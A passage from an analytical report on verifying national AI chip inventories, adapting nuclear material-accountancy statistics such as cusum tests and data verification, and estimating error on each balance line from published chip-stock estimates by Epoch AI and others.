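A country can lower its chance of being caught by spreading the diversion over several years. If it takes 32,400 chips in one year, inspectors have a 95 percent chance of noticing. If it takes 8,100 a year for four years, each annual balance has about a 20 percent chance of setting off the alarm, and the chance that at least one of the four does is about 60 percent.

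Testing the sum of the four annual differences makes the diversion easier to detect, because the missing chips accumulate faster than the errors. After four years, the total removed is four times the first year's amount, but sigma has only doubled. An alarm on the four-year total would detect the diversion about 77 percent of the time, with the same overall chance of a false alarm as the four annual tests. But the result comes only after four years, when the country may already have used the chips for what it wanted.

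Systematic errors remove even this advantage, because if the country's records are wrong by the same amount in the same direction every year, the accumulated error grows as fast as the accumulated diversion. In the worst case, the invented country's flows would add 16,500 chips to sigma each year, and the smallest detectable diversion would stay at about 54,000 chips a year however long the inspectors waited. A steady bias produces the same series of balances as a steady diversion, so someone has to find the source of the bias without relying on the balances.

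### Checking more often

More frequent balances make a sudden removal much easier to detect. If inspectors close the balance every month and the monthly errors are independent, each month's sigma is much smaller than the annual one, so a large removal in a single month would be obvious.

Monthly tests do worse than a single annual test against a slow removal, as Burr and colleagues point out. With twelve tests a year, inspectors have to raise the threshold to 2.63 monthly sigma to keep the annual false-alarm rate at 5 percent. A diversion of 3.29 annual sigma, spread evenly over the year, adds only 0.95 monthly sigma to each balance. The twelve monthly tests would detect it about 44 percent of the time, while one annual test would detect it 95 percent of the time.

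Sequential tests try to get the best of both by carrying evidence forward from one balance to the next. One of the most versatile is Page's cumulative sum, or cusum. Inspectors divide each month's difference by its sigma, correct it for any connection with earlier months, and update a running score:

new score = old score + this month's result − 0.5

If the score would fall below zero, they reset it to zero. An honest country's score keeps returning to zero because of the 0.5 subtracted each month. A run of small shortfalls makes it climb:

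| Month | Shortfall, in monthly sigmas | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 3.9 |

If the alarm is set at a score of about 3.7, an honest country would trigger a false alarm roughly once every 20 years. In this example, the alarm goes off in month 8, although no single month comes close to 2.63 sigma.

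Burr and colleagues tested the method in simulations, with the false-alarm rate again at about one in 20 years. When a diverter took 1.65 annual sigma within one short balance period, the annual test caught it 50 percent of the time and the cusum 96 percent. They also simulated a diverter who took 3.3 annual sigma evenly from month 7 to month 18. Splitting the diversion equally between two annual balances cut the annual test's chance of detection from 95 to 75 percent.

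The cusum did only slightly better against this diverter, at 79 percent. Running it alongside an annual test gave 88 percent, but the paper elsewhere gives 89 percent for the cusum alone, so it is unclear whether the combination helped. A moving 12-month total worked best in this case, catching the diversion 95 percent of the time, but inspectors would have to know in advance that the diversion would last 12 months. No test is best against every pattern of removal, which is one reason statisticians have proposed so many. *Statistical methods detecting loss materials using NRTA data* (1995) compares eight of them on the kind of data expected from Rokkasho.

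Nuclear plants call the combination of frequent balances and sequential tests **near-real-time accounting**. In principle, it could greatly improve the Rokkasho result. One week's throughput there is about 154 kg, so a 1 percent error is only 1.5 kg, and the smallest detectable sudden removal would be about 5 kg, less than one significant quantity. But a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, as Lyman notes, so operators could not do one every week and have to estimate what is inside the equipment while it runs. The *Near real time material accountancy technical status report* (1983) suggests that they could not directly measure the plutonium in one central part of the process, where solvents separate it from the uranium.

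Near-real-time accounting also performed poorly at THORP, the English plant with the leaking pipe. In 2001 its operator and the European inspectorate had described the method as fully operational there. The leak eventually released about 190 kg of plutonium, nearly 24 significant quantities, and the growing loss went unnoticed for eight months. The loss did show up in the accounts before the safety instruments detected it, but nobody was trying to hide it, and the plant was supposed to have some of the best accounting in the world.

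### False alarms in many countries

The expected number of false alarms grows with the number of balances inspectors check. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate per balance, 20 honest countries that each close one balance a year would produce one false alarm a year on average. If each country closed a balance every quarter, the average would be four a year.

Even a good test could produce mostly false alarms if diversions are rare. Suppose inspectors have a 95 percent chance of catching a diversion of a given size and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has been diverted. If one balance in 100 hides a diversion of that size, every 100 balances would produce about one true alarm and five false ones. If one in 20 does, about half of the alarms would be real.

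Inspectors could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold. To limit them to one every 20 years across all 80 quarterly balances, they would need a threshold of about 3.2 sigma, which would raise the smallest detectable diversion from 3.29 to about 4.9 sigma. In the invented country's first year, that would mean roughly 76,000 chips instead of 51,000.

The alternative is to keep the lower threshold and investigate every alarm, which only works if investigations are quick and countries don't treat each one as an accusation. Lyman describes nuclear accounting discrepancies that stayed unresolved for years or even decades because the IAEA was reluctant to treat them as violations. A test that catches 95 percent of diversions achieves little if its alarms go unresolved for that long.

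### Falsified records

The formula applies only if the diverter leaves the records unaltered and hopes the shortfall will pass for honest error. If the hypothetical country diverts 51,000 chips and reports them as scrap, raising its reported scrap from 30,000 to 81,000, its books will balance as well as before, and a smaller sigma would not reveal the diversion.

A country can also combine the two methods. To divert 51,000 chips, it might report an extra 20,000 as scrap, which is less conspicuous than reporting all 51,000, and leave the other 31,000 to look like accounting error. The inspectors' chance of detecting the diversion would fall from 95 percent to about 64 percent.

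A country may also know more about its errors than the inspectors do. If officials discover that their books leave out 20,000 chips, they can remove that many without causing a shortfall. The probabilities in the formula assume that the diverter doesn't know whether the errors will produce a surplus or a shortfall.

*Inspection games*, a survey of the mathematics of inspection, models material accountancy separately from data verification, in which inspectors decide whether a country's reports are true. *Optimal Data Verification Tests* (Avenhaus, Battenberg and Falkowski, 1991) describes data verification as a problem where one side reports a set of figures and the inspector uses his own measurements to decide whether to accept them.

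Suppose the country claims to have a million chips, 2,000 at each of 500 sites, but has secretly removed 50,000. Its reported closing inventory matches its books, so the number of chips unaccounted for is zero. The inspectors choose 50 sites at random, count the chips at each, and subtract each count from the reported figure. Because they visited a tenth of the sites, they multiply the total difference by ten to estimate how far the country has overstated its inventory. They add this estimate to the number of chips unaccounted for.

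If the country took 100 chips from every site, each of the 50 visits would reveal a shortage of 100, and the inspectors would estimate the total missing at exactly 50,000. The country would do better to empty 25 sites completely, because the inspectors might not visit any of them. With 50 random visits, they would still have a 93 percent chance of finding at least one empty site and learning that the country had lied. But they might find one or five, so their estimate of the missing chips could be anywhere from 20,000 to 100,000.

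With plutonium, the operator's and inspectors' instruments never agree exactly, so the differences between their measurements have their own standard deviation and alarm threshold. Counting chips largely avoids this problem, as long as the inspectors can tell real chips from dummies.

Belfield similarly thinks random checks of a chip register would probably be enough to reveal diversion, because a data center that can train the most advanced models needs so many chips. That seems plausible for chips missing from declared sites, although the chance of catching smaller diversions falls quickly. If the country had emptied only 12 sites, the same 50 visits would have a 72 percent chance of finding one. Site visits also don't reveal whether chips reported as scrap were destroyed, or whether the country left some imports off its books. The exporter's records provide a check on shipments between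 countries. When the IAEA matches such records for nuclear material, it leaves out only amounts below about 0.002 significant quantities, or 16 grams of plutonium.

In *Accountancy Verification*, Avenhaus and Canty (1996) discuss whether inspectors should use the operator's figures at all, given that they inspect because the operator might be lying. The material balance depends on those figures, and ignoring them would discard a lot of information, since inspectors usually measure only a sample and the operator's records cover everything. But the records are useful as evidence only to the extent that inspectors can check them against something the operator does not control.

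## The chip balance line by line

The nuclear material balance needs only small changes to work for AI chips, and Baker counts verified accounting among the things that uranium and high-end AI chips have in common (Baker compares the two in an appendix). For one country over one accounting period:

Chips unaccounted for = (opening stock + production + imports − exports − scrap) − (installed chips + chips in storage or transit)

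The first bracket is the book inventory, and the second is what inspectors find. Resale has no separate term because a sale between two companies in the same country leaves the national total unchanged, and a sale abroad is an export. Storage needs a term because a chip may spend months in a warehouse or on a truck before anyone switches it on.

### Objects with serial numbers

A finished AI chip is a solid object that a manufacturer can number and an inspector can find. A data center is therefore an item facility in the IAEA's terms, like a store of fuel assemblies, and should have exactly zero chips unaccounted for.

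The accounts can still disagree because most of the balance comes from records, and some records are missing, such as the invoice for a few dozen chips that a university bought years ago. Others are late because a shipment that leaves one country in December may reach the next in January. Two companies may use different units, or a government may keep its chipmakers' output secret.

At a nuclear plant, the operator can estimate sigma by testing a scale against known weights and measuring how far its readings scatter. There is no such test for the chance that a clerk forgot to record a chip shipment. Inspectors would have to learn the typical size of record errors by closing many balances and investigating the differences. No inspectorate has yet closed a balance for chips, so for now any sigma for one is partly a guess.

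### From wafer to rack

A chip becomes a countable item only when it leaves the packaging plant. Before that, the accounting is more like that of a plant that handles powder. The factory prints many logic dies on each silicon wafer and discards the defective ones. The share that works, called the yield, varies with die size and the manufacturing process.

Suppose a plant starts 10,000 wafers with room for 60 dies each, and each chip needs two good dies. At a yield of 80 percent the plant can make 240,000 chips, and at 70 percent it can make 210,000. Inspectors who know the number of wafers but have to guess the yield could not tell whether someone had taken enough good dies for 30,000 chips and reported them as defective. Packaging also has losses. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expected raw packaging capacity to double every year, but reduced that by a factor of 1.2 for harder manufacturing,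 including lower yields.

Wafer records are also a poor guide to what a plant is making. Dean estimates that AI chips used at most 3 percent of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023, so nearly all the wafers there were for other products. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast, based on wafer allocations, that Amazon would get 1.1 million Trainium2 chips in 2025, or 1.4 million if the wafers set aside for the next model went to Trainium2 instead.

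After packaging, the chips are countable, but people count different things. The most common way to install Nvidia's Blackwell chips is a rack called the NVL72. One rack contains:

| Unit | Number per rack |
|---|---|
| Logic dies | 144 |
| Packaged chips | 72 |
| Superchips (two chips and a conventional processor) | 36 |
| H100e | about 182 |

The last figure uses the 2.53 H100e per chip in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

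Nvidia's own figures have caused confusion over whether "GPU" means a packaged chip or a die. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed a slide putting the company's shipments of Blackwell GPUs outside China at 6 million through October. According to the small print, each chip counted as two GPUs, so You et al. read the figure as 3 million packaged chips with two dies each. Anyone who missed the small print would have overcounted by 3 million chips, or about 7.5 million H100 equivalents. That is about half the world total of just over 15 million that The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a few months later.

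An ordinary H100 server has 8 chips and an NVL72 has 72. If a clerk records both as servers, a delivery of 1,000 servers could contain 8,000 chips or 72,000.

Mistakes like these are systematic, since they multiply every record they affect by the same factor. They are also fairly easy to catch, because a factor of exactly two or nine stands out. Differences in how inventories define "AI chip" are harder to notice. Dean includes only chips with a total processing performance (operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each) of at least 4,000, which is just below that of Nvidia's A100 from 2020. The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China, scores about 2,400. You et al. include it, and cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped about a million of them in 2024. Two inventories of China's chips could therefore differ by about a million even if both were compiled honestly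 and no chips were missing.

### Opening stock

An inspectorate would build the opening figure from chipmakers' past sales ledgers and chip owners' asset registers. Ownership is concentrated enough to make this practical. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But these companies have data centers in many countries, so their registers also have to show where each chip is.

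The remaining 29 percent and the oldest chips are harder to account for, because Epoch AI's ownership data does not capture every owner and is weaker for the years before 2023. There is even less public information about where chips are located, although it has improved quickly. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, so an outsider would still have no address for more than half of it.

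Errors in the opening stock are mostly systematic and can overstate or understate it. If a country omits small purchases from years ago, its books understate the stock, and the unrecorded chips create a surplus that could conceal a diversion of the same size. If it still lists chips that were thrown away, those chips will appear to be missing.

The invented country in the previous section had a 2 percent error on this line. That might be realistic for a government that can order its companies to open their registers. An outside analyst's error would be much larger.

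### Production

Domestic production is zero for most countries. Even the United States gets many of its chips from Taiwanese plants. An Nvidia chip packaged in Taiwan enters the American balance as an import, even though an American company designed and sold it.

Where a country makes AI chips, the packaging plant and the chip designer know how many passed testing and shipped. Their counts should be very accurate, probably to within a fraction of a percent, but this helps only someone who can see the records. Estimates made without them can be far off. You et al. collected estimates of Huawei's 2025 AI chip production that range from 200,000 (US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis).

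Part of that gap may come from different definitions. The lower figure may include only chips made entirely within China, whereas Huawei had also used logic dies from TSMC and imported memory. A balance needs a rule for counting such chips. Without one, a chip could be counted twice if the customs office records the imported die as a chip and the packaging plant records the finished chip again, or missed if each assumes that the other has recorded it.

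The simplest rule is probably to start the national chip account at the end of packaging and keep a separate account for dies and memory. Yield would still cause measurement problems in the die account, but they would no longer affect the count of finished chips. Dean expected packaging and memory to limit chip production through 2027, so unpackaged dies could pile up and would also need to be counted.

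### Imports and exports

At least three parties should have a record of each international shipment: the seller, the exporting country's customs office and the importing country's. The seller's invoice is usually the best record for counting chips, since it has to specify the product. Customs records are easier for outsiders to get, but many give a value and a broad category instead of a number of chips.

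Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, nearly five times as much as a year earlier. You et al. collected prices ranging from about $24,000 per chip for H100 servers sold to the largest cloud companies to as much as $55,000 per chip for Blackwell racks that Apple reportedly bought. At these prices, the exports contained roughly 34,000 to 78,000 AI chips if all the systems were AI servers, and fewer if some were ordinary servers.

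The two customs offices can also record different values for the same trade. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the pattern consistent with smuggling. Whatever the cause, a book inventory based on the Malaysian figure would still include $3.2 billion of servers that had left Malaysia. At the same prices, that is between 58,000 and 133,000 chips if all of them were AI servers.

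Some errors in trade records are random, such as a mistyped quantity. The large ones are systematic, such as a customs category that mixes AI servers with ordinary ones, or an exporter's habit of naming the next port as the destination. Smuggled chips leave no import record, so any that inspectors found would appear as a surplus.

Searching trade documents for the names of particular chips avoids the problem of broad categories but misses every shipment whose papers don't name them. C4ADS searched six months of records this way and concluded that it had almost certainly undercounted. Customs data can still be useful for broad comparisons, and Epoch AI began using it in October 2026 to estimate national shares of AI hardware. A balance needs something closer to monitoring every shipment, which the United States asked Malaysia to do in 2025 for Nvidia chips entering the country, according to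 Malaysia's trade minister (Fortune, 2025).

Exports are usually the smaller problem because most countries export few AI chips. Trading hubs are an exception. If 250,000 chips enter a country in a year and 230,000 leave, a 5 percent error in exports is 11,500 chips, more than half of the 20,000 that should have stayed.

### Failures and scrap

Data center operators keep maintenance logs, manufacturers record faulty chips returned under warranty, and recyclers may issue certificates for what they destroy. None of them necessarily follows a chip through its whole life, and they have little reason to keep careful records of broken chips.

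Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 model gives some idea of how often chips fail. Over 54 days on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs interrupted training 148 times, and faults in their memory another 72 times. If each fault had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost about 9 percent of its chips per year. The true rate was presumably lower, because a reset or repair can often get a faulty chip working again.

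Warranty replacements can create errors when only part of the exchange is recorded. If a customer returns a broken chip and receives a new one, the number of working chips stays the same. But if the books include the replacement and not the return, they show an extra chip in the country, which will appear to be missing at the next count.

Most chips are retired because they are obsolete, not because they break. You et al. put the typical lifespan at between three and six years. Epoch AI leaves retired chips in its totals because recent sales are so much larger than old ones that retirements barely affect the stock. That is reasonable for estimating the world's total computing power, but an auditor needs more precision.

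If sales of computing power grow by a factor of 2.5 every year, chips more than three years old make up 6.4 percent of all computing power ever sold, and chips more than six years old make up 0.4 percent. Not knowing whether chips last three years or six leaves 6 percent of cumulative sales in doubt. For a country that has bought a million H100e, that is 60,000 H100e, and the number of physical chips could be larger because older chips are less powerful. The smallest detectable diversion in the invented country's balance was 51,000 chips.

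Errors in reported scrap are likely to be biased in one direction, because people forget to report chips they have thrown away much more often than they report throwing away chips they still have. Unreported scrap makes the book inventory higher than the physical inventory, just as diversion would.

### Resale and rental

Resale within a country can still corrupt the records. If the seller forgets to remove the chips from its register, the country will count them twice. If the buyer forgets to add them, the country may not count them at all. Individual mistakes like these are roughly random. They are probably most common among smaller companies, which have less reason than a large cloud provider to keep a detailed register.

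Rental can produce much larger errors. Epoch AI notes that cloud companies own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. If SpaceX declared these chips as their owner and Anthropic declared them as their user, the American inventory would count them twice and be too high by more than 220,000. The same error could occur with the 110,000 chips that SpaceX has agreed to rent to Google from October 2026.

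An agreement can prevent most of this duplication by making one party responsible for declaring the chips, preferably whoever controls the building, since inspectors would go there. Duplicates would also show up if both companies reported serial numbers and not just totals.

### Chips in boxes

Chipmakers record a sale when they deliver the hardware, often to a server maker rather than the company that will use it. Someone then has to assemble the servers, ship them and install them in a data center with enough power and cooling. Epoch AI assumes this takes between half a quarter and two quarters, with a median of one. CoreWeave, a cloud company, used to report about three months from delivery to earning revenue, and by late 2025 had cut this to weeks. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many Blackwell installations by months, even though the cloud companies already had the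 servers.

When a stock is growing quickly, even a short delay affects a large part of it. Google's AI computing power grew about 3.7-fold in 2025, so what it owned a quarter before the end of the year was only about 72 percent of what it owned at the end. Epoch AI's full model gives these figures for the end of 2025:

| | Owned (H100e) | Running (H100e) | Not yet running (H100e) | Share running |
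|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 million | 3.42 million | 1.56 million | 69% |
| Meta | 2.31 million | 1.72 million | 0.59 million | 74% |

The shares are calculated from an assumed delay, not from a count of idle chips, and Epoch AI says that detailed evidence about such delays is lacking. Its 90 percent interval for the share of Google's chips that are installed runs from 55 to 88 percent, which would leave 0.6 to 2.2 million H100e in boxes or awaiting installation.

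Owners and shippers should know where these chips are, so their records could remove most of this uncertainty. But stored chips are unusually hard to check independently. They draw no power and produce no heat, and software can't report their serial numbers until they are installed in a running server, so an inspector has to visit the warehouse and open some of the boxes. A country could also plausibly claim for months that missing chips were still in transit.

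Errors on this line are mostly systematic. Power shortages or a fault in a new chip model can delay installation across the industry at once, so a count that covers only running chips will be too low everywhere.

### What a week is worth

Storage also creates a timing problem. If the shipping ledger closes on Friday and the inspectors' count is as of the previous Friday, the ledger will include a week of deliveries that the count does not.

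The size of this gap depends on growth. Epoch AI earlier found that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which means doubling every seven months, or about 30.4 weeks. A stock of 20 million H100e would then grow in one week by

20 million × (2^(1/30.4) − 1) ≈ 460,000 H100e

Two records with closing dates a week apart would differ by that much even if no chips were missing. The world had roughly 20 million H100e around the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts Meta's 2.31 million H100e at about 10 percent of the world total, which implies a total of about 23 million.

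Growth now seems slower. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge of roughly 6-fold in 2023. There are signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant. At 2.5-fold a year, sales double every nine months, and a stock of 20 million H100e growing at the same rate would increase by about 360,000 in a week. This estimate may be slightly too low, because the stock keeps growing faster than sales for a while after a period of faster growth.

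The percentage matters more than either number because the stock has grown since. At the slower rate, a stock of 40 million H100e would grow by more than 700,000 a week. As a check on the order of magnitude, Nvidia said that by April 2025 the largest cloud companies were installing almost 1,000 NVL72 racks a week, which is almost 72,000 chips, or about 180,000 H100e. That figure covers only one product, and the stock was much smaller then.

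Companies' financial calendars can separate their records by much more than a week. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, ended its fourth quarter of 2025 on November 2, while Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January. Epoch AI converts both to calendar quarters by assuming that sales were constant within each period, which it acknowledges is slightly wrong when sales are growing. New products can also ship before they appear in a company's accounts. Nvidia had started shipping its Rubin chips by October 2026, but its latest accounts, which covered the period to July, included no Rubin sales.

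Part of the timing error cancels in an annual balance. Suppose inspectors count installed chips at the start and end of the year, and the shipping ledger always records chips a week before inspectors can count them. Chips in transit at the start of the year will appear as a surplus, and those in transit at the end will appear as a shortage. If deliveries were constant, the two would cancel completely. If deliveries grow 2.5-fold over the year, the surplus will offset only 40 percent of the shortage, leaving 60 percent. For the stock of 20 million, that is about 210,000 H100e.

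The invented country produces and imports 450,000 chips a year, or about 8,700 a week. If closing dates differ by a week, the resulting error can be more than half of the country's sigma of 15,500. A one-line instruction to use the same closing date for everything and list whatever is in transit on that date could prevent this.

### Which lines matter most

The invented country's balance assumed that inspectors could count every chip without error, including those in storage. If chips take a quarter of a year to install, about 112,500 of its million chips would be in warehouses or on the road when the accounts close. Suppose inspectors are uncertain about 10 percent of those, count the installed chips perfectly, and keep the earlier error rates for everything else:

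| Line | Chips | Error | Error in chips | Share of σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 600,000 | 2% | 12,000 | 39% |
| Storage and transit | 112,500 | 10% | 11,250 | 34% |
| Imports | 250,000 | 3% | 7,500 | 15% |
| Scrap | 30,000 | 20% | 6,000 | 10% |
| Production | 200,000 | 1% | 2,000 | 1% |
| Exports | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 | under 1% |

Sigma rises from about 15,500 to 19,200 chips, and the smallest detectable diversion rises from 51,000 to about 63,000. Resale within the country adds nothing to the total as long as nobody counts a chip twice.

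The error rates are judgments, because published evidence does not give the error an inspectorate would make on any line. It supports only a rough length for the installation delay and the fact that trade records and service lives are uncertain. The ranking of the largest errors could therefore easily change. Storage would overtake opening stock if the storage error were 11 percent instead of 10, or once a first complete count replaced the old sales ledgers as the source of the opening figure. Scrap could also move up over the next few years, as the first generation of chips bought in very large numbers, in 2023 and 2024, reaches the end of its service life.

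Production is near the bottom only because this country lets inspectors see its chipmakers' records. If inspectors had to rely instead on estimates as scattered as those for Huawei, an error of 50 percent would be plausible. That would be 100,000 chips on this line alone, and it would raise the smallest detectable diversion to about 335,000 chips, a third of the country's total.

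## What published estimates of chip stocks imply

The closest empirical evidence for the error rates in a chip balance is the uncertainty that outside analysts report for their own estimates. Epoch AI publishes the most complete set of estimates, covering chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and explains its methods in enough detail to show where the errors come from.

### Estimating sales that companies don't disclose

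Epoch AI's method for each company depends on what that company discloses.

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, and it totaled $263.5 billion from early 2022 to October 2025. In their model, You et al. divide each quarter's revenue among chip types, using Nvidia's comments to investors, and then divide each share by an estimated price. For Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and H200) sold in 2024, they assume an average price of $25,000 to $32,000. Sales of $10 billion could therefore represent 312,500 to 400,000 chips. The revenue also includes some software and some complete servers, which cost more per chip, so the price range has to be wide enough to allow for them.

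AMD's figures are harder to use because the company combines its AI chips with ordinary server processors in one revenue line. You et al. estimate that AI chips made up 25 to 40 percent of that line in the second quarter of 2025, or $0.8 to $1.3 billion. They estimate that the MI325X, one model on sale at the time, cost $10,000 to $20,000. If AMD had sold only that model, it could have sold anywhere from 40,000 to 130,000 chips.

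Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. Roughly $13 billion of that came from custom processors, including perhaps $12 billion from Google. The model estimates the price of a TPU by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of the chip's logic, memory, packaging and other parts. Broadcom's gross margin is probably between 50 and 65 percent. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50 percent margin and about $14,300 at 65 percent, so uncertainty about the margin alone can change the estimated number of chips by more than 40 percent.

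For Amazon, the best evidence is two data center campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, that it built for Anthropic. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggest that they hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI thinks this is roughly half of all the Trainium2 chips Amazon has deployed, partly because Amazon's revenue from renting them out grew by 150 percent in the quarter after the campuses came online. It therefore estimates a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. The campuses provide a solid minimum for the total, but the number of chips elsewhere is much less certain, and Epoch AI has less confidence in its Amazon figures than in any of the others.

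Epoch AI estimates Huawei's numbers by comparing other analysts' counts, giving more weight to the more detailed ones. It then converts the result into computing power.

For most of these estimates, the model draws many random combinations of prices, revenue shares and other inputs from assumed ranges. It reports the median result and the range that contains the middle 90 percent. This interval reflects the analysts' uncertainty about their inputs, so it will be too narrow if they have left out a source of error or chosen too narrow a range for a price.

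### Twenty million H100-equivalents

Epoch AI published its first total, more than 15 million H100e, in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* in January 2026. Stanford University's AI Index put the figure at 17.1 million a few months later, according to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. By spring, Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 had reached about 20 million. Part of the increase came from newer sales data, since the first release used Nvidia accounts that ended in October 2025, and part may have come from revisions to the model.

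According to a Russian report on Epoch AI's figures, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the peak 8-bit capacity of all AI chips ever sold grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. At that rate, a stock of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 would have grown to roughly 33 million by the middle of 2026. The calculations below use the end-of-2025 total because the published ownership data are from that date.

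News reports often treat these totals as numbers of chips. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues write in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world's data centers hold about 20 million AI chips, citing Epoch AI. Business Today gives the Stanford figure as 17.1 million GPUs in one paragraph and as the equivalent of that many H100s in another. But one million H100 equivalents could be about 395,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips or 1.5 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips.

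The choice of unit also affects which missing chips seem most important. Epoch AI's second measure is based on how many requests a chip can serve at once when running AI agents, so it gives more weight to memory and to the connections between chips. Blackwell chips made up about 73 percent of the world's capacity by this measure in mid-2026, compared with 50 percent of its peak 8-bit capacity. An inspectorate concerned mainly with running AI systems would therefore want to be especially careful with its Blackwell records. But this measure is also calculated from specifications, and in a test with one real model, a Blackwell system achieved only about half of the predicted throughput.

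### How wide the intervals are

Most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate, but some are much narrower. For Nvidia's A100 in the first quarter of 2022, the central estimate is 147,645 chips, with an interval from 113,423 to 191,482, a factor of 1.3 either way. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's total TPU stock at almost 4 million H100e, with an interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. Summing many quarters makes this total somewhat more certain than a typical quarter's estimate, but less so than if the errors were unrelated.

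The cloud company CoreWeave has the narrowest interval because it has filed chip counts with the US securities regulator. Epoch AI estimates that it owned 520,000 chips at the end of 2025, with an interval of 507,000 to 534,000. Under the rule that the smallest detectable diversion equals the width of the 90 percent interval, CoreWeave's would be about 27,000 chips, or 5 percent of its stock.

Even this estimate may be less certain than it looks. Epoch AI inferred most of CoreWeave's 2025 growth from the power capacity of its data centers, because the company stopped giving chip counts. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had deployed 781,000 H100e by the end of the year, with an interval from 758,000 to 805,000. As a check, Epoch AI multiplied CoreWeave's power capacity by the computing power per megawatt at another company's data center and got 734,000. Epoch AI considers this a match, but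 it is 6 percent lower than the estimate and falls outside the interval. The check is crude because the two companies may use different mixes of chips, so it doesn't prove that the interval is too narrow.

### Nvidia's own numbers

The best test of the model is Jensen Huang's count of the chips that Nvidia had shipped outside China through October 2025. The capacity figures here use 2.53 H100e for each Blackwell chip:

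| | Model | Nvidia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell chips | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| All chips | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |
| Capacity (H100e) | 10.7 million | 11.6 million | −7% |

The total number of chips is almost right because the two errors partly cancel. If the model assigns too much of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper, it will count too many Hoppers and too few Blackwells. The errors cancel less well in computing power, because each Blackwell has more than twice as much as a Hopper. The difference is 2 percent in chips but 7 percent in computing power, or almost 900,000 H100e.

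These errors are small compared with a factor of 1.5, but they are limited evidence that the intervals are wider than necessary, because the Hopper comparison is not an independent test. You and colleagues found a bug in their code that had made the prices for 2024 and 2025 higher than they intended, which lowered the chip count. When they fixed it, the model produced more Hopper chips than Nvidia had disclosed, so they raised their price assumptions until the total was about the same as before, which partly explains the close match.

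Huang said that Nvidia had earned $100 billion from the 4 million Hopper chips, or $25,000 each, but You and colleagues attribute about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper. That revenue implies 5 million chips at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at $30,000. They prefer the higher price because a company is unlikely to round 5 million down to 4 million. That seems reasonable, but it means they used the disclosed total to help choose the price with which their model estimates that same total.

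The Blackwell comparison is more informative because You and colleagues did not adjust their estimate to close the gap. They suggest their prices may be too high, or that Nvidia sold more of the cheaper versions than they assumed. Rounding is an unlikely explanation, since the slide gave 6 million dies and the model implies about 5 million. This is only one comparison, for one generation of chips from the company with the best disclosures, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the estimates for Amazon or Huawei are.

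### Changing the assumptions about TPUs

In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its estimates for Google after getting feedback from experts. The new version assumed that Google's suppliers switch quickly from one generation of TPU to the next, with little overlap, and that Broadcom makes slightly less profit on each chip. The revision had very different effects on the three totals:

| Estimate for Google's TPUs | Change |
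|---|---|
| Total cost | +2.7% |
| Number of chips | +5.3% |
| Computing power | +36% |

Broadcom's revenue limits how much Google could have spent, so the total cost barely changed. The number of chips changed only slightly more. But with purchases moved from older models to newer ones, the same spending bought much more computing power.

If the same correction applied to the latest estimate of almost 4 million H100e, the old assumptions would have given about 2.9 million, which is below the current 90 percent interval's lower bound of 3.1 million. Analysts using public information could therefore have been confident in either range, depending on how they thought Google's production lines worked. The difference of roughly one million H100e would come from a changed assumption about the mix of chips.

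This is a reason for auditors to keep the book inventory as a count of chips by model. When the analysts revised their assumptions, a balance in H100e would have shown a sudden gap of more than a third, compared with about 5 percent for a balance in chips. A total count of chips is not enough, because a country could replace new chips with the same number of old ones.

### Four counts of Huawei's chips

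The estimates of Huawei's production are much further apart than Epoch AI's intervals suggest. In 2025 Huawei made two main AI chips, the Ascend 910B and the more powerful 910C. Epoch AI's figures imply that a 910B is worth about 0.35 H100e and a 910C about 0.77, which makes it possible to convert the other analysts' estimates into the same unit:

| Source for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total chips | H100e |
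|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | about 550,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | about 390,000 |
| US Commerce Department | | | 200,000 | at most 155,000 |
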